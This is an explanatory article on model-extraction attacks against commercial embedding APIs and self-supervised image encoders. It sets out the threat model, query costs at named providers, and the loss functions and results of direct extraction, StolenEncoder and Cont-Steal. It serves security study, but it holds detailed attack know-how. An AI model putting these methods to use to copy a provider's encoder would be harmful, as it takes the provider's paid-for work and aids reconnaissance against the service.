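# Extraction attacks on embedding APIs and self-supervised encoders

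## Embedding services and what it means to copy an encoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding (some papers say representation or feature vector). Companies including OpenAI, Google and Cohere run encoders on their own servers and sell embeddings through an API, which lets a customer's program send inputs and get their embeddings back. The customer never receives the encoder itself, but can use enough of these inputs and embeddings as examples to train another network to do much the same. Computer scientists call this model extraction or model stealing. The provider's network is the target encoder (or "victim"), and the attacker's copy is the surrogate encoder.

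### Encoders and embeddings

OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* explains that the distance between two embeddings measures how related the two texts are. A toy example shows this with three invented numbers per sentence, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands.

| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| The cat slept on the sofa. | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) |
| A kitten is napping on the couch. | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) |
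| The central bank raised interest rates. | (0.00, 0.28, 0.96) |

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. All three vectors above have length 1, so no division is needed. OpenAI also scales its vectors to length 1, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*. For the cat and the kitten, the sum is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0 = 0.96, so the vectors nearly coincide even though the two sentences share hardly any words. The similarity is 0.17 for the cat and the bank, and 0.22 for the kitten and the bank.

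Customers use this geometry for downstream tasks such as search and classification. A search engine embeds its documents once and stores the vectors in an index. It then embeds each incoming query and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A company can sort support emails by training a small classifier on the emails' embeddings instead of the raw text.

### Contrastive training

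Most of these encoders owe much of their quality to self-supervised learning, which means training on unlabelled data with a signal that comes from the data itself. For example, a network can be trained to predict a hidden word in a sentence. Contrastive learning is the standard family of methods for images, and the method that appears most often in the extraction literature is SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020.

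SimCLR starts from a batch of *N* unlabelled images. A program makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it, flipping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey. That gives 2*N* altered images, or views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and two views of different images form a negative pair. The encoder *f* maps each view to a vector, and a second, much smaller network *h*, the projection head, maps that vector to another one. Training then adjusts both networks so that positive pairs end up close together and negative pairs far apart. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, give the loss for one positive pair of views, *i* and *j*, as:

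$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(h(f(\tilde{x}_i)),\, h(f(\tilde{x}_j)))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1,\, k \neq i}^{2N} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(h(f(\tilde{x}_i)),\, h(f(\tilde{x}_k)))/\tau\right)}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the two views of one image, sim is cosine similarity, and $\tilde{x}_k$ runs over every view in the batch except $\tilde{x}_i$ itself. The developer sets the temperature *τ*, a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. A candidate whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 1.1 times the weight when *τ* is 1, and about 2.7 times the weight when *τ* is 0.1. The total loss is the sum over all positive pairs.

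This is the InfoNCE loss. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for view *i* from 2*N* − 1 candidates, which are the partner itself and 2(*N* − 1) views of other images. With 256 images in a batch, there are 511 candidates. An encoder that gives every candidate the same score has a loss of ln 511, about 6.2, and the loss falls towards zero as the true partner's score rises above the others.

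Developers usually discard the projection head after training, as *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) notes. They keep the encoder *f*, and an embedding service returns its output, *f*(*x*). For SimCLR with a ResNet-50, a common image network, that output is 2,048 numbers per image. An attacker therefore sees the encoder's output but not the projection head's output, on which the developer computed the loss.

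Among other methods, MoCo takes its negative examples from a queue of vectors saved from earlier batches, and SimSiam uses no negative pairs. With each method, the trained encoder gives similar vectors to an image and to altered versions of it, a regularity that attackers later exploited.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies contrastive learning to pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same length. Each batch holds *N* images with their *N* captions, and training raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers it for every mismatched pair. CLIP thus learns to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image. Because the two encoders share one space, a photograph of a dog lies near the text "a photo of a dog", and a user can search pictures with words. An attacker may want only one of the encoders. Liu and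 colleagues copied the image encoder, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

### What customers send, receive and pay

A customer of an embedding service sends text, or with some services images, audio or video, and receives one vector per input. Providers charge by the amount of input, usually per million tokens, where a token is a chunk of text about four characters long. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists no charge for the output, which is the part an attacker wants.

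List prices in late 2026 are low. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page lists that model, the company's strongest encoder, at $0.13 per million tokens and the smaller version at $0.02. Voyage AI's *Pricing* lists its current text models at $0.02 to $0.12 per million tokens, after a free allowance of 200 million tokens for most of them. Vector sizes come from OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2*, Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* and MongoDB, the database company that owns Voyage AI.

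| Provider | Model | Input | Numbers per vector (default) | Price per million text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-large | text | 3,072 | $0.13 |
| Google | gemini-embedding-001 | text | 3,072 | $0.15 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini Embedding 2 | text, images, audio, video | 3,072 | $0.20 |
| Voyage AI | voyage-4-large | text | 1,024 | $0.12 |
| Voyage AI | voyage-4-lite | text | 1,024 | $0.02 |
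| Voyage AI | voyage-multimodal-3.5 | text, images, video | 1,024 | $0.12 |

The Embed 5 models from Cohere, a Canadian company, take text and images and return 2,048 numbers by default. Customers of all these providers can ask for shorter vectors to save storage, often with little loss in quality. For example, OpenAI reported that its large model's embeddings, cut from 3,072 numbers to 256, still beat the full 1,536-number embeddings of its 2022 model on MTEB, a common benchmark of English tasks.

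An image costs more to embed than a short text, but still very little. Google charges $0.00012 per image for Gemini Embedding 2. Voyage AI charges by the pixel, which comes to between $0.00003 and $0.0012 per image.

An attacker can embed one million passages of 100 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, for $13 with OpenAI's large model or $20 with Gemini Embedding 2. With voyage-4-large it costs nothing, because the total fits inside the free allowance. Embedding a hundred thousand images costs $12 at Google's price. OpenAI's rate limit for the tier just above the free one is a million tokens per minute, so the million passages would take less than two hours if each request carries several of them. By contrast, Dziedzic and colleagues cite an estimate that training a single large BERT, a text encoder from 2018, can cost more than a million dollars.

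Those API bills show that the price of queries alone will not deter many people. They don't include the attacker's own computing costs, or show whether a million passages are enough for a good copy.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Liu and colleagues describe one with two parties, a provider and a customer who is secretly an attacker. The attacker has black-box access, which means it can send any input to the API and read the vector that comes back, but cannot inspect the network's parameters or internal activity. The inputs it sends are called the query set, a collection of unlabelled texts or images that the attacker already owns or has gathered from the internet.

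Liu and colleagues test three cases that differ in how closely the query set resembles the target's training data. The query set may be a subset of the training data, which is plausible if the provider also gathered its data from the public internet. It may be different data from the same distribution, or data from another distribution, as when the provider trained on private data that the attacker knows nothing about. The last case is the hardest for the attacker and probably the most realistic for a commercial service.

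The attacker may not know the target's architecture either, in which case it picks a network expressive enough to imitate the target. Liu and colleagues give ResNet-34, a mid-sized image network, as an example. Some providers disclose limited details. Cohere, for instance, says its two Embed 5 models have about 2.4 billion and 1 billion parameters, which helps an attacker choose the surrogate's size but doesn't reveal the full architecture. The attacker also doesn't need to know the target's training method, because it trains its surrogate on the returned vectors and can skip contrastive pre-training. Dziedzic and colleagues also consider attackers who know the provider's image alterations, loss function or training set, but success in those settings is weaker evidence of a threat to a real service.

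The attacker's motives are mostly economic. It can sell the surrogate as a rival service, or use it privately and stop paying for the API. Dziedzic and colleagues add that an attacker can use a local copy for reconnaissance, to look for inputs that fool the target or try to extract private training data. In each case the attacker wants to send as few queries as possible, since each one costs money.

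Encoder extraction is easy to confuse with two other attacks. Embedding inversion reconstructs the text behind a given embedding, so the victim is the person whose text it was. In weight theft, the attacker breaks into the provider's systems and takes the stored parameters, which gives them the original encoder without any training.

### Two kinds of copy

An attacker can aim for a useful copy, whose embeddings work about as well as the target's for search and classification, or for an interchangeable copy, whose vector for any input is close enough to the target's to replace it.

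The toy example shows how much these aims can differ. Suppose a surrogate produces the same vectors as the target, except that the first and third numbers are swapped. Every cosine similarity within the surrogate's own space stays the same, so cat and kitten still score 0.96. For a customer who embeds everything with the surrogate, it is as good as the original. But suppose a customer already has an index built with the target and searches it with a query embedded by the surrogate. The surrogate's vector for the cat sentence is (0.00, 0.60, 0.80). Against the stored vectors, it scores 0.36 for the cat, 0.48 for the kitten and 0.94 for the central bank, so the search ranks the central bank sentence first.

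Interchangeability has commercial value, and providers advertise it. Cohere's two Embed 5 models share one embedding space, and the company recommends indexing documents with the larger model and querying with the faster one. MongoDB says that all Voyage series 4 models produce compatible embeddings, including one model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker with an interchangeable copy of a service could offer its customers a cheaper way to query the indexes they have already paid to build. If the copy were useful but not interchangeable, those customers would have to embed every document again.

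The extraction papers blur the two aims somewhat. Liu and colleagues define success by the accuracy of downstream classifiers, but their method trains the surrogate to match the target's vectors. An attacker may not know in advance which tasks the copy will serve, and similar vectors should give similar accuracy on any task. That reasoning holds, but good accuracy does not show that the vectors match. In one result from Dziedzic and colleagues, a surrogate reached 67.3% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, whereas a perfect replica would have matched its target's 65.1%.

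For images, the standard measure of an encoder's usefulness is linear-probe accuracy. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a single linear layer on top of it with labelled examples from a downstream task, and records the accuracy on test images. Because the layer is so simple, a high score has to come mostly from the embeddings. A copy's score means little unless it is compared with the target's score on the same task and with the score of an encoder that the attacker could have trained on the query set alone, without the API. If the copy does not beat that second encoder, the attack has gained nothing of value from the API.

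For text, where search is the main use, the usual measure is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Each relevant document in the top ten earns credit, which is multiplied by 1/log₂(*r* + 1), where *r* is the document's rank. Dividing the total by the highest total any ordering could reach, then multiplying by 100, gives a score from 0 to 100. If a query has just one relevant document, the score is 100 when that document ranks first, 63 when second, 50 when third and 0 when it misses the top ten.

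Agreement between two encoders measures whether they are interchangeable. The simplest test embeds inputs from outside the query set with both encoders and averages the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each input. The swapped surrogate above would do badly on this test, scoring 0.36 on the cat sentence, even though it performs flawlessly within its own space. A looser test trains a classifier on each encoder and counts how often the two classifiers give the same label, including when both are wrong. The most demanding test for a search service indexes documents with the target, embeds queries with the surrogate, and measures how far nDCG@10 drops below the score the target gets when it handles both.

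## Why an embedding gives away more than a label

Most earlier work on model extraction dealt with classifiers, which return a category such as "dog" or a probability for each category. Dziedzic and colleagues hypothesised that an encoder's much larger output makes it easier to copy. In their experiments and others, embeddings did give away more than labels, but the vector's length probably explains less of the difference than one would conclude from the raw numbers.

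### Counting the bits

A label from a ten-class classifier carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and only if all ten classes are equally likely. If the classifier puts 90% of the attacker's images into one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the average label carries about 0.8 bits. A SimCLR embedding from a ResNet-50 contains 2,048 numbers. Stored as 32-bit floats, they have room for 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 bits, almost 20,000 times the label's maximum.

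Most of that capacity holds nothing useful, partly because the numbers are more precise than they need to be. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) copied image encoders and found that rounding the returned embeddings had little effect on the copies or on ordinary use, so the last digits can't matter much. If three significant digits are enough, each number carries about 10 useful bits out of 32.

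The numbers in a vector also carry overlapping information. If a network computes 3,072 outputs as linear combinations of 1,024 internal features, 1,024 well-chosen outputs determine the rest. The number of degrees of freedom can be lower still. A point on a circle has two coordinates, but a single angle fixes both. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network whose internal vectors spanned 40 dimensions although they depended on only 8 underlying numbers. This overlap is probably one reason OpenAI's customers can cut a vector from 3,072 numbers to 256 and lose so little.

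It is hard to say how many of the 65,536 bits are usable, but even if only 1% were, one embedding would still carry as much information as about 200 ten-class labels. Adding classes barely narrows the gap, because a thousand-class label carries at most 10 bits. *Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) points out that the information in a label grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, whereas the information that a full set of class scores gives about how a model generalises grows in proportion to that number.

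### Solving for a linear layer

A bit count doesn't show how an attacker would use the extra information. The simplest case is an encoder whose last step is a linear map from 1,024 internal features to 3,072 outputs, attacked by someone who can already compute those features for any input. The map is a matrix *W* with 3,072 × 1,024 = 3,145,728 unknown weights. A query with features *h* returns *y* = *Wh*, which gives the attacker 3,072 equations. After 1,024 queries there are as many equations as unknowns. With the feature vectors as the columns of a square matrix *H*, and the returned embeddings as the columns of *Y*, the solution is:

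$$Y = WH \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YH^{-1}$$

The inverse exists as long as the queries' feature vectors are linearly independent. If the outputs contain no noise, the attacker recovers every weight exactly. At OpenAI's price for its large model, 1,024 queries of 100 tokens each would cost just over one cent.

Suppose the same features feed a ten-class classifier, and the API returns only the winning class. If the answer is "cat", the attacker learns that the cat score was at least as high as each of the other nine, which gives nine inequalities and no equations. Further queries narrow the range of possible weights but never single out one set, because a classifier with every weight doubled would return the same labels.

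The attacker would need the same 1,024 queries if the encoder returned one number instead of 3,072, because each output has its own 1,024 weights and the attacker solves for them using that output's values alone. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves a similar result for knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When both are linear classifiers with *d* weights, gradient descent recovers the teacher's weights exactly from *d* examples, even though the teacher supplies just one probability per example. In the linear case, then, the advantage over labels comes from having exact numbers, even if there is only one per query.

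A real attacker does not know the features and so cannot fully separate them from *W*, because a different mixture of features, with weights adjusted to compensate, gives the same outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovers a language model's last layer only up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. For 1,024 features, that matrix would have about a million entries.

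The ambiguity gets worse below the last layer. In one of Khilar's toy networks, an attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a lower layer without altering any output. Adding a pair of neurons that cancel each other out also leaves every output the same, so no number of queries can distinguish the altered network from the original.

This rules out recovering the original weights, but an attacker who wants a working copy only needs a network that behaves the same way. The main difficulty is the nonlinear layers. Because of them, the attacker has no formula like the one above and has to train a surrogate by gradient descent, which may fail. The theory of linear distillation doesn't establish how many queries that takes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the linear models require student and teacher to share the same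 features, which is unrealistic when the student is a much smaller network.

### Copies trained on embeddings and on labels

Dziedzic and colleagues compared embeddings and labels directly. Their target was a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It returned 512 numbers per image, a quarter of the 2,048 used in the bit count. They added a CIFAR10 classification layer to the same encoder to make a target that returned labels. They trained surrogates on either the embeddings or the labels and measured the surrogates' accuracy on three downstream tasks.

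| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Surrogate trained on embeddings | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Surrogate trained on labels, new final layer for each task | 66.9 | 56.0 | 38.1 |
| Surrogate trained on labels, used as it was | 65.6 | 52.4 | 32.1 |

The third row is the fairer comparison, because there the label-trained surrogate has a linear probe for each task. It trails the embedding-trained surrogate by 8.6 percentage points on CIFAR10 and on STL10, and by 31.5 points on SVHN. STL10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR10, whereas SVHN consists of house numbers. A likely explanation is that CIFAR10 labels leave out information that doesn't help tell cats from trucks, including much of what a network needs to read digits.

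Sha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the query set instead of the downstream task. They too attacked a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, and measured agreement between the surrogate's classifier and the target's. With CIFAR10 images as queries, agreement was 0.785 for the surrogate trained on embeddings and 0.712 for the one trained on labels. With SVHN images as queries, the figures were 0.507 and 0.192. Random guessing among ten classes would score about 0.1, so the label-trained surrogate had learned very little.

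That collapse makes sense, because a CIFAR10 classifier has to label every house number as a frog, a ship or another of its classes, and that label may depend on incidental details of colour and background. The embedding still records how house numbers differ from one another. This matters for attacks on commercial services, because an attacker usually can't match their training data.

Class probabilities fall between labels and embeddings, since they are exact numbers but there are only ten of them. When Sha and colleagues used STL10 images as queries, a surrogate trained on probabilities reached 0.359 accuracy, compared with 0.500 for one trained on embeddings. Unlike in the linear example, exact numbers alone did not close the gap.

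### The effect of the training loss

These experiments can't establish that longer outputs make copying easier, because when the researchers switched from labels to embeddings, they also changed what the numbers described and how they trained the surrogate. A label is a category, so it calls for a classification loss. An embedding allows contrastive losses or losses that measure the distance between vectors.

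The choice of loss can matter more than the switch from labels to embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10 with 9,000 queries and the InfoNCE loss. With the same number of queries and a Wasserstein loss, which measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, accuracy fell to 63.9%. The surrogate trained on labels reached 66.9%. Sha and colleagues, using CIFAR10 queries, got an agreement of 0.213 when they trained on embeddings with KL divergence, a loss designed for probabilities, and 0.845 with their own contrastive method.

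Embeddings made better copies possible, which matters in practice because an attacker can choose the best loss. A badly chosen loss can remove that advantage entirely. Neither of these comparisons isolated the effect of length. To do that, researchers could train surrogates of one encoder with the same loss and query set, and vary only how many numbers they return from each embedding.

### What happens when only the number of outputs grows

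Distillation research comes closer to such a test, although the teacher's owner usually cooperates and the student often trains on the teacher's own data. Müller and colleagues sorted CIFAR10's ten classes into two groups of five and trained a student to tell the groups apart. Trained on labels alone, the student reached 89.1% accuracy. Adding the teacher's prediction, a single real number per image, raised that to 90.1%. Matching 128 numbers from the teacher's second-to-last layer also gave 90.1%, but training was slower. The best result, 91.4%, came from using ten outputs of a teacher that had learned to divide each group into five subclasses of its own.

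The student therefore did better with ten numbers than with 128, at least on this task. Müller and colleagues suggest that this is because the 128 numbers included directions irrelevant to the classification, which the student also had to learn to match. That explanation is less reassuring for an embedding service, because its customers have different tasks, and a direction that is useless for one may be essential for another. The ten-output teacher was also trained with an extra loss, so the number of outputs was not the only difference.

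*Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a student without retraining the teacher. The method uses directions in the teacher's embeddings to split each class into artificial subclasses, then trains the student to predict the subclasses with an ordinary classification loss. It beat the best competing method by 1.85% on Amazon reviews and 0.88% on Sentiment140, a set of 1.6 million short texts. These gains are modest, and some of the competing methods already used the teacher's embeddings.

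More outputs may help mainly when examples are scarce. On a large set of advertising clicks from Criteo, Müller and colleagues' student models reached 71.6% accuracy with or without the subclass outputs, though the outputs made training faster. The outputs improved accuracy only when the researchers cut the training data to a tenth. An attacker who pays for each query is closer to the case with less data.

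Two theoretical papers from 2026 also suggest that richer outputs can speed up learning without changing the solution it reaches. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) compares training on true labels with training on a teacher's predictions. In their model, both lead to the same solution, but training on predictions gives less error after a given number of examples because it removes the random variation in the labels. The benefit shrinks as the labels become more predictable. It applies only loosely to extraction, because a target model normally gives the same image the same label each time.

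Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, studied a network that learns a second output alongside its main one. In their linear model, with the weight on the main task fixed, the second output lowers the final error by at most about 17%, by averaging out noise in the training targets. An API's embeddings contain very little noise, so an attacker would gain almost nothing this way. But they also found that, from some starting weights, nonlinear networks trained successfully only with the second output, which could help an attacker.

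Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on length in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student to match a separate set of its outputs that the digit training had not used. The student learned to recognise digits even though it saw only random noise as input. Its accuracy rose sharply as the number of matched outputs grew from one, then levelled off between five and ten. They explain the rise algebraically. If the student matches *k* linear outputs of a hidden layer, the errors on one input can correct that layer in at most *k* directions. Once those directions cover what the task needs, extra outputs add little.

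Li and colleagues then tried a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose internal vectors have 3,584 numbers. The teacher had a hidden preference for cats and named them as its favourite animal about 90% of the time, compared with about 3% for an unmodified model. A student that matched 500 randomly chosen numbers from each vector picked cats about 88% of the time. The rate was 50–63% with two to five numbers and about 6% with one. If encoders behave similarly, an attacker could still learn a lot from an API that returned only the largest entries of each embedding.

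There are two reasons to doubt that they do. In the digit experiment, the student learned nothing unless it started from the same initial weights as the teacher, and an attacker can at best guess the starting point of a commercial encoder. A preference for cats is also much simpler to pass on than the relative positions of millions of texts, so a good copy of an encoder may need far more than 500 numbers per query.

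## Training a copy of an image encoder

To copy an image encoder, an attacker first gathers unlabelled images. It sends each one to the API once and stores the vector that comes back. It then feeds the same images to a new network with random weights, and adjusts the weights until the network's vectors resemble the stored ones. Sha and colleagues call this the conventional attack, because it treats the vector much as earlier attacks on classifiers treated the label. Their training loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between the target's vector, $f_t(x)$, and the surrogate's, $f_s(x)$:

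$$\mathrm{MSE}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_s(x)_j - f_t(x)_j\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of entries in each vector. Training takes many passes, or epochs, through the query set *D*, but the attacker reuses the stored vectors. The attacker therefore needs only |*D*| queries, one per image, however long training lasts.

Later attacks change the loss, give the surrogate altered versions of the images, or both. Most experiments comparing them used small academic models as targets. A typical target is a ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square. Liu and colleagues trained theirs in 12.5 hours on one graphics card. Cohere's two Embed 5 models have about 90 and 210 times as many parameters, so these experiments are better evidence of which attack works best than of how well any would work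 on a commercial service.

### Direct extraction

Dziedzic and colleagues called their version direct extraction and used it to compare losses. MSE is computed on each image separately. With contrastive losses such as InfoNCE and SoftNN (soft nearest neighbours), the target's and the surrogate's vectors for the same image form a positive pair, and vectors for different images form negative pairs. SupCon also uses class labels, so the attacker needs a labelled query set.

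The table gives linear-probe accuracy for copies of their CIFAR10 encoder, each made with 9,000 queries.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| SoftNN | 76.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| InfoNCE | 75.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| MSE | 75.5 | 64.8 | 58.8 |
| SupCon, with labels | 78.5 | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| Recreated projection head | 59.9 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| Access to the real projection head | 75.6 | 65.0 | 69.8 |

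SoftNN came within about two percentage points of the target's accuracy on CIFAR10 and within one on STL10. The queries came from CIFAR10's test set, which has only 10,000 images. If the accuracy test used the same images, the CIFAR10 column overstates the copies' accuracy, especially SupCon's, because SupCon also used the labels. SoftNN's lead depended on the target. When Dziedzic and colleagues copied an encoder trained on SVHN, SoftNN reached 48.4% on CIFAR10, behind MSE at 51.2% and InfoNCE at 56.3%.

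The last two rows are for a more elaborate attack, in which the attacker tries to rebuild the discarded projection head so as to compute the loss on its output, as the developer did. The attacker sends two altered versions of each image to the API and trains a small network to give similar outputs for the two returned vectors. The attacker then passes both the target's and the surrogate's vectors through this network and computes the loss on the results.

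Extraction with a rebuilt head reached only 59.9% on CIFAR10, and even the real head did not beat direct extraction there. This is likely because a head trained to ignore alterations discards information about colour or position that the surrogate could have learned from the full vector. Rebuilding the head helped with some losses, including InfoNCE, but hurt with MSE. It also requires guessing the developer's training process.

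A provider can also spot pairs of altered images more easily. Dziedzic and colleagues built a detector that compared the head's outputs for different queries. At one setting, it caught 79% of such pairs but also flagged 15.5% of unrelated images. An attacker can avoid this check by sending each image once, unaltered.

Their larger target was a public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. The downstream tasks included CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The attacker's queries in this table came from ImageNet's training images.

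| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| InfoNCE, 50,000 queries | 65.2 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| InfoNCE, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| InfoNCE, 200,000 queries | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| InfoNCE, 250,000 queries | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |
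| MSE, 200,000 queries | 56.1 | 22.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 87.6 |

With 250,000 queries, which would cost $30 at Google's current price per image, the copy was within two points of the target on Fashion-MNIST but more than 14 points behind on CIFAR100. Fashion-MNIST is too easy to be a good test, since even the MSE copy did well on it. The CIFAR100 score was still rising at the largest budget, so more queries would probably have helped. The drop on SVHN at 200,000 queries suggests that individual results are noisy.

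Whether the target had seen the query images during training made little difference. The InfoNCE copy scored 65.2% on CIFAR10 when the 50,000 query images came from ImageNet's training set and 64.0% when they came from its test set.

### StolenEncoder: one query for many altered images

A small query set is easy to overfit. The surrogate can learn to reproduce the stored vectors for a few thousand images without learning what the target would do with others. Liu and colleagues addressed this by also training the surrogate on altered images, as SimCLR does. Their loss starts with the basic attack's requirement that the two encoders agree on the original images:

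$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\left(f_t(x),\, f_s(x)\right)$$

The function *d* measures the distance between two vectors. Liu and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance. If *A*(*x*) is a randomly altered copy of image *x*, for instance flipped or turned grey, the encoders should agree on that too:

$$\mathcal{L}_2' = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\left(f_t(A(x)),\, f_s(A(x))\right)$$

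Training the copy takes many queries because it works better with a newly altered version of each image in every epoch, and the attacker must query the API for each version's vector. Over *e* epochs that takes *e*|*D*| queries, plus |*D*| for the originals, or (*e* + 1)|*D*| in total.

But contrastive training has already taught the target to give similar vectors to an image and its altered versions, so $f_t(A(x)) \approx f_t(x)$. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the vector they would have to buy with the one they already have:

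$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\left(f_t(x),\, f_s(A(x))\right)$$

The surrogate sees the altered image and learns to match the target's vector for the original, so the attack needs only |*D*| queries. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\mathcal{L}_2$, where *λ* sets the weight of the altered images. Accuracy rose with *λ* and then levelled off, and the final setting was 20. By the triangle inequality, using the original's vector in place of the altered image's changes each image's term in $\mathcal{L}_2$ by at most $d(f_t(x), f_t(A(x)))$, the distance the target's vector moves when the image is altered.

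Liu and colleagues tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR10, with 2,500 ImageNet photographs as queries and 100 epochs of training. The downstream task was to classify images from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Method | Queries | Accuracy on GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoder | – | 80.67 |
| SimCLR encoder trained on the 2,500 images alone | 0 | 71.40 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ only, no altered images | 2,500 | 51.50 |
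| $\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\mathcal{L}_2'$, buying every vector | 252,500 | 79.11 |
| $\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\mathcal{L}_2$ (StolenEncoder) | 2,500 | 79.17 |

Reusing the stored vectors cut the number of queries by a factor of 101 without reducing accuracy. The 0.06-point difference is well within the noise, since the paper elsewhere reports 79.43% for StolenEncoder on the same task.

An attacker who trained a SimCLR encoder on the same 2,500 images without using the API got 71.40%. Using the target's vectors with altered images added just under eight points. The basic attack scored 20 points lower than the SimCLR encoder, so in this test the API was worth paying for only if the attacker used altered images.

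The attacker doesn't need to know which image alterations the provider used in training, because different combinations of four common ones all gave high accuracy. The attacker doesn't need the provider's data either. Copies of the CIFAR10 encoder scored 78.81% with queries from the encoder's training set, 78.84% with other CIFAR10 images and 79.43% with ImageNet photographs. But ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR10, so this is a weak test of whether unfamiliar data would work.

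Some copies are more accurate than their targets, so accuracy reported as a percentage of the target's needs careful interpretation. A target using VGG19, an older type of network, scored 26.88% on GTSRB, while its ResNet-34 copy scored 41.69%. The copy can't have got all of that accuracy from the target. The excess probably comes from the copy's better architecture and its own training on altered images.

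### Cont-Steal: comparing each image with the others

Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, combines altered images with a contrastive loss. For each image $x_i$ in a batch of *N*, the attacker makes two altered versions. It sends one, $\tilde{x}_{i,t}$, to the target and gives the other, $\tilde{x}_{i,s}$, to the surrogate. The two resulting vectors form the positive pair. The surrogate's vector forms negative pairs with the target's vectors for other images, and also with the surrogate's own vectors for other images. The loss for image *i* is:

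$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(\tilde{x}_{i,s}), f_t(\tilde{x}_{i,t}))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(\tilde{x}_{i,s}), f_t(\tilde{x}_{k,t}))/\tau\right) + \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(f_s(\tilde{x}_{i,s}), f_s(\tilde{x}_{k,s}))/\tau\right)}$$

As in SimCLR, sim is cosine similarity and *τ* is the temperature. With Sha and colleagues' batch size of 128, each surrogate vector must be matched to the target's vector for the same image among 255 candidates, 128 from the target and 127 from the surrogate. A surrogate trained with MSE can lower its loss considerably by outputting roughly the average vector for every image. This doesn't work with the contrastive loss, because the vectors of different images would then be impossible to tell apart.

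Cont-Steal reached an accuracy of 0.714 against a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, compared with 0.457 for the basic attack with MSE. STL10 was both the query set and the downstream task. Cont-Steal differs from the basic attack in both its loss and its use of altered images. Another experiment in the same paper, with CIFAR10 as the downstream task, helps separate the effects of these two changes.

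| Accuracy on CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 queries | STL10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack (MSE) | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| StolenEncoder | 0.808 | 0.767 |
| InfoNCE | 0.828 | 0.797 |
| Cont-Steal | 0.854 | 0.828 |

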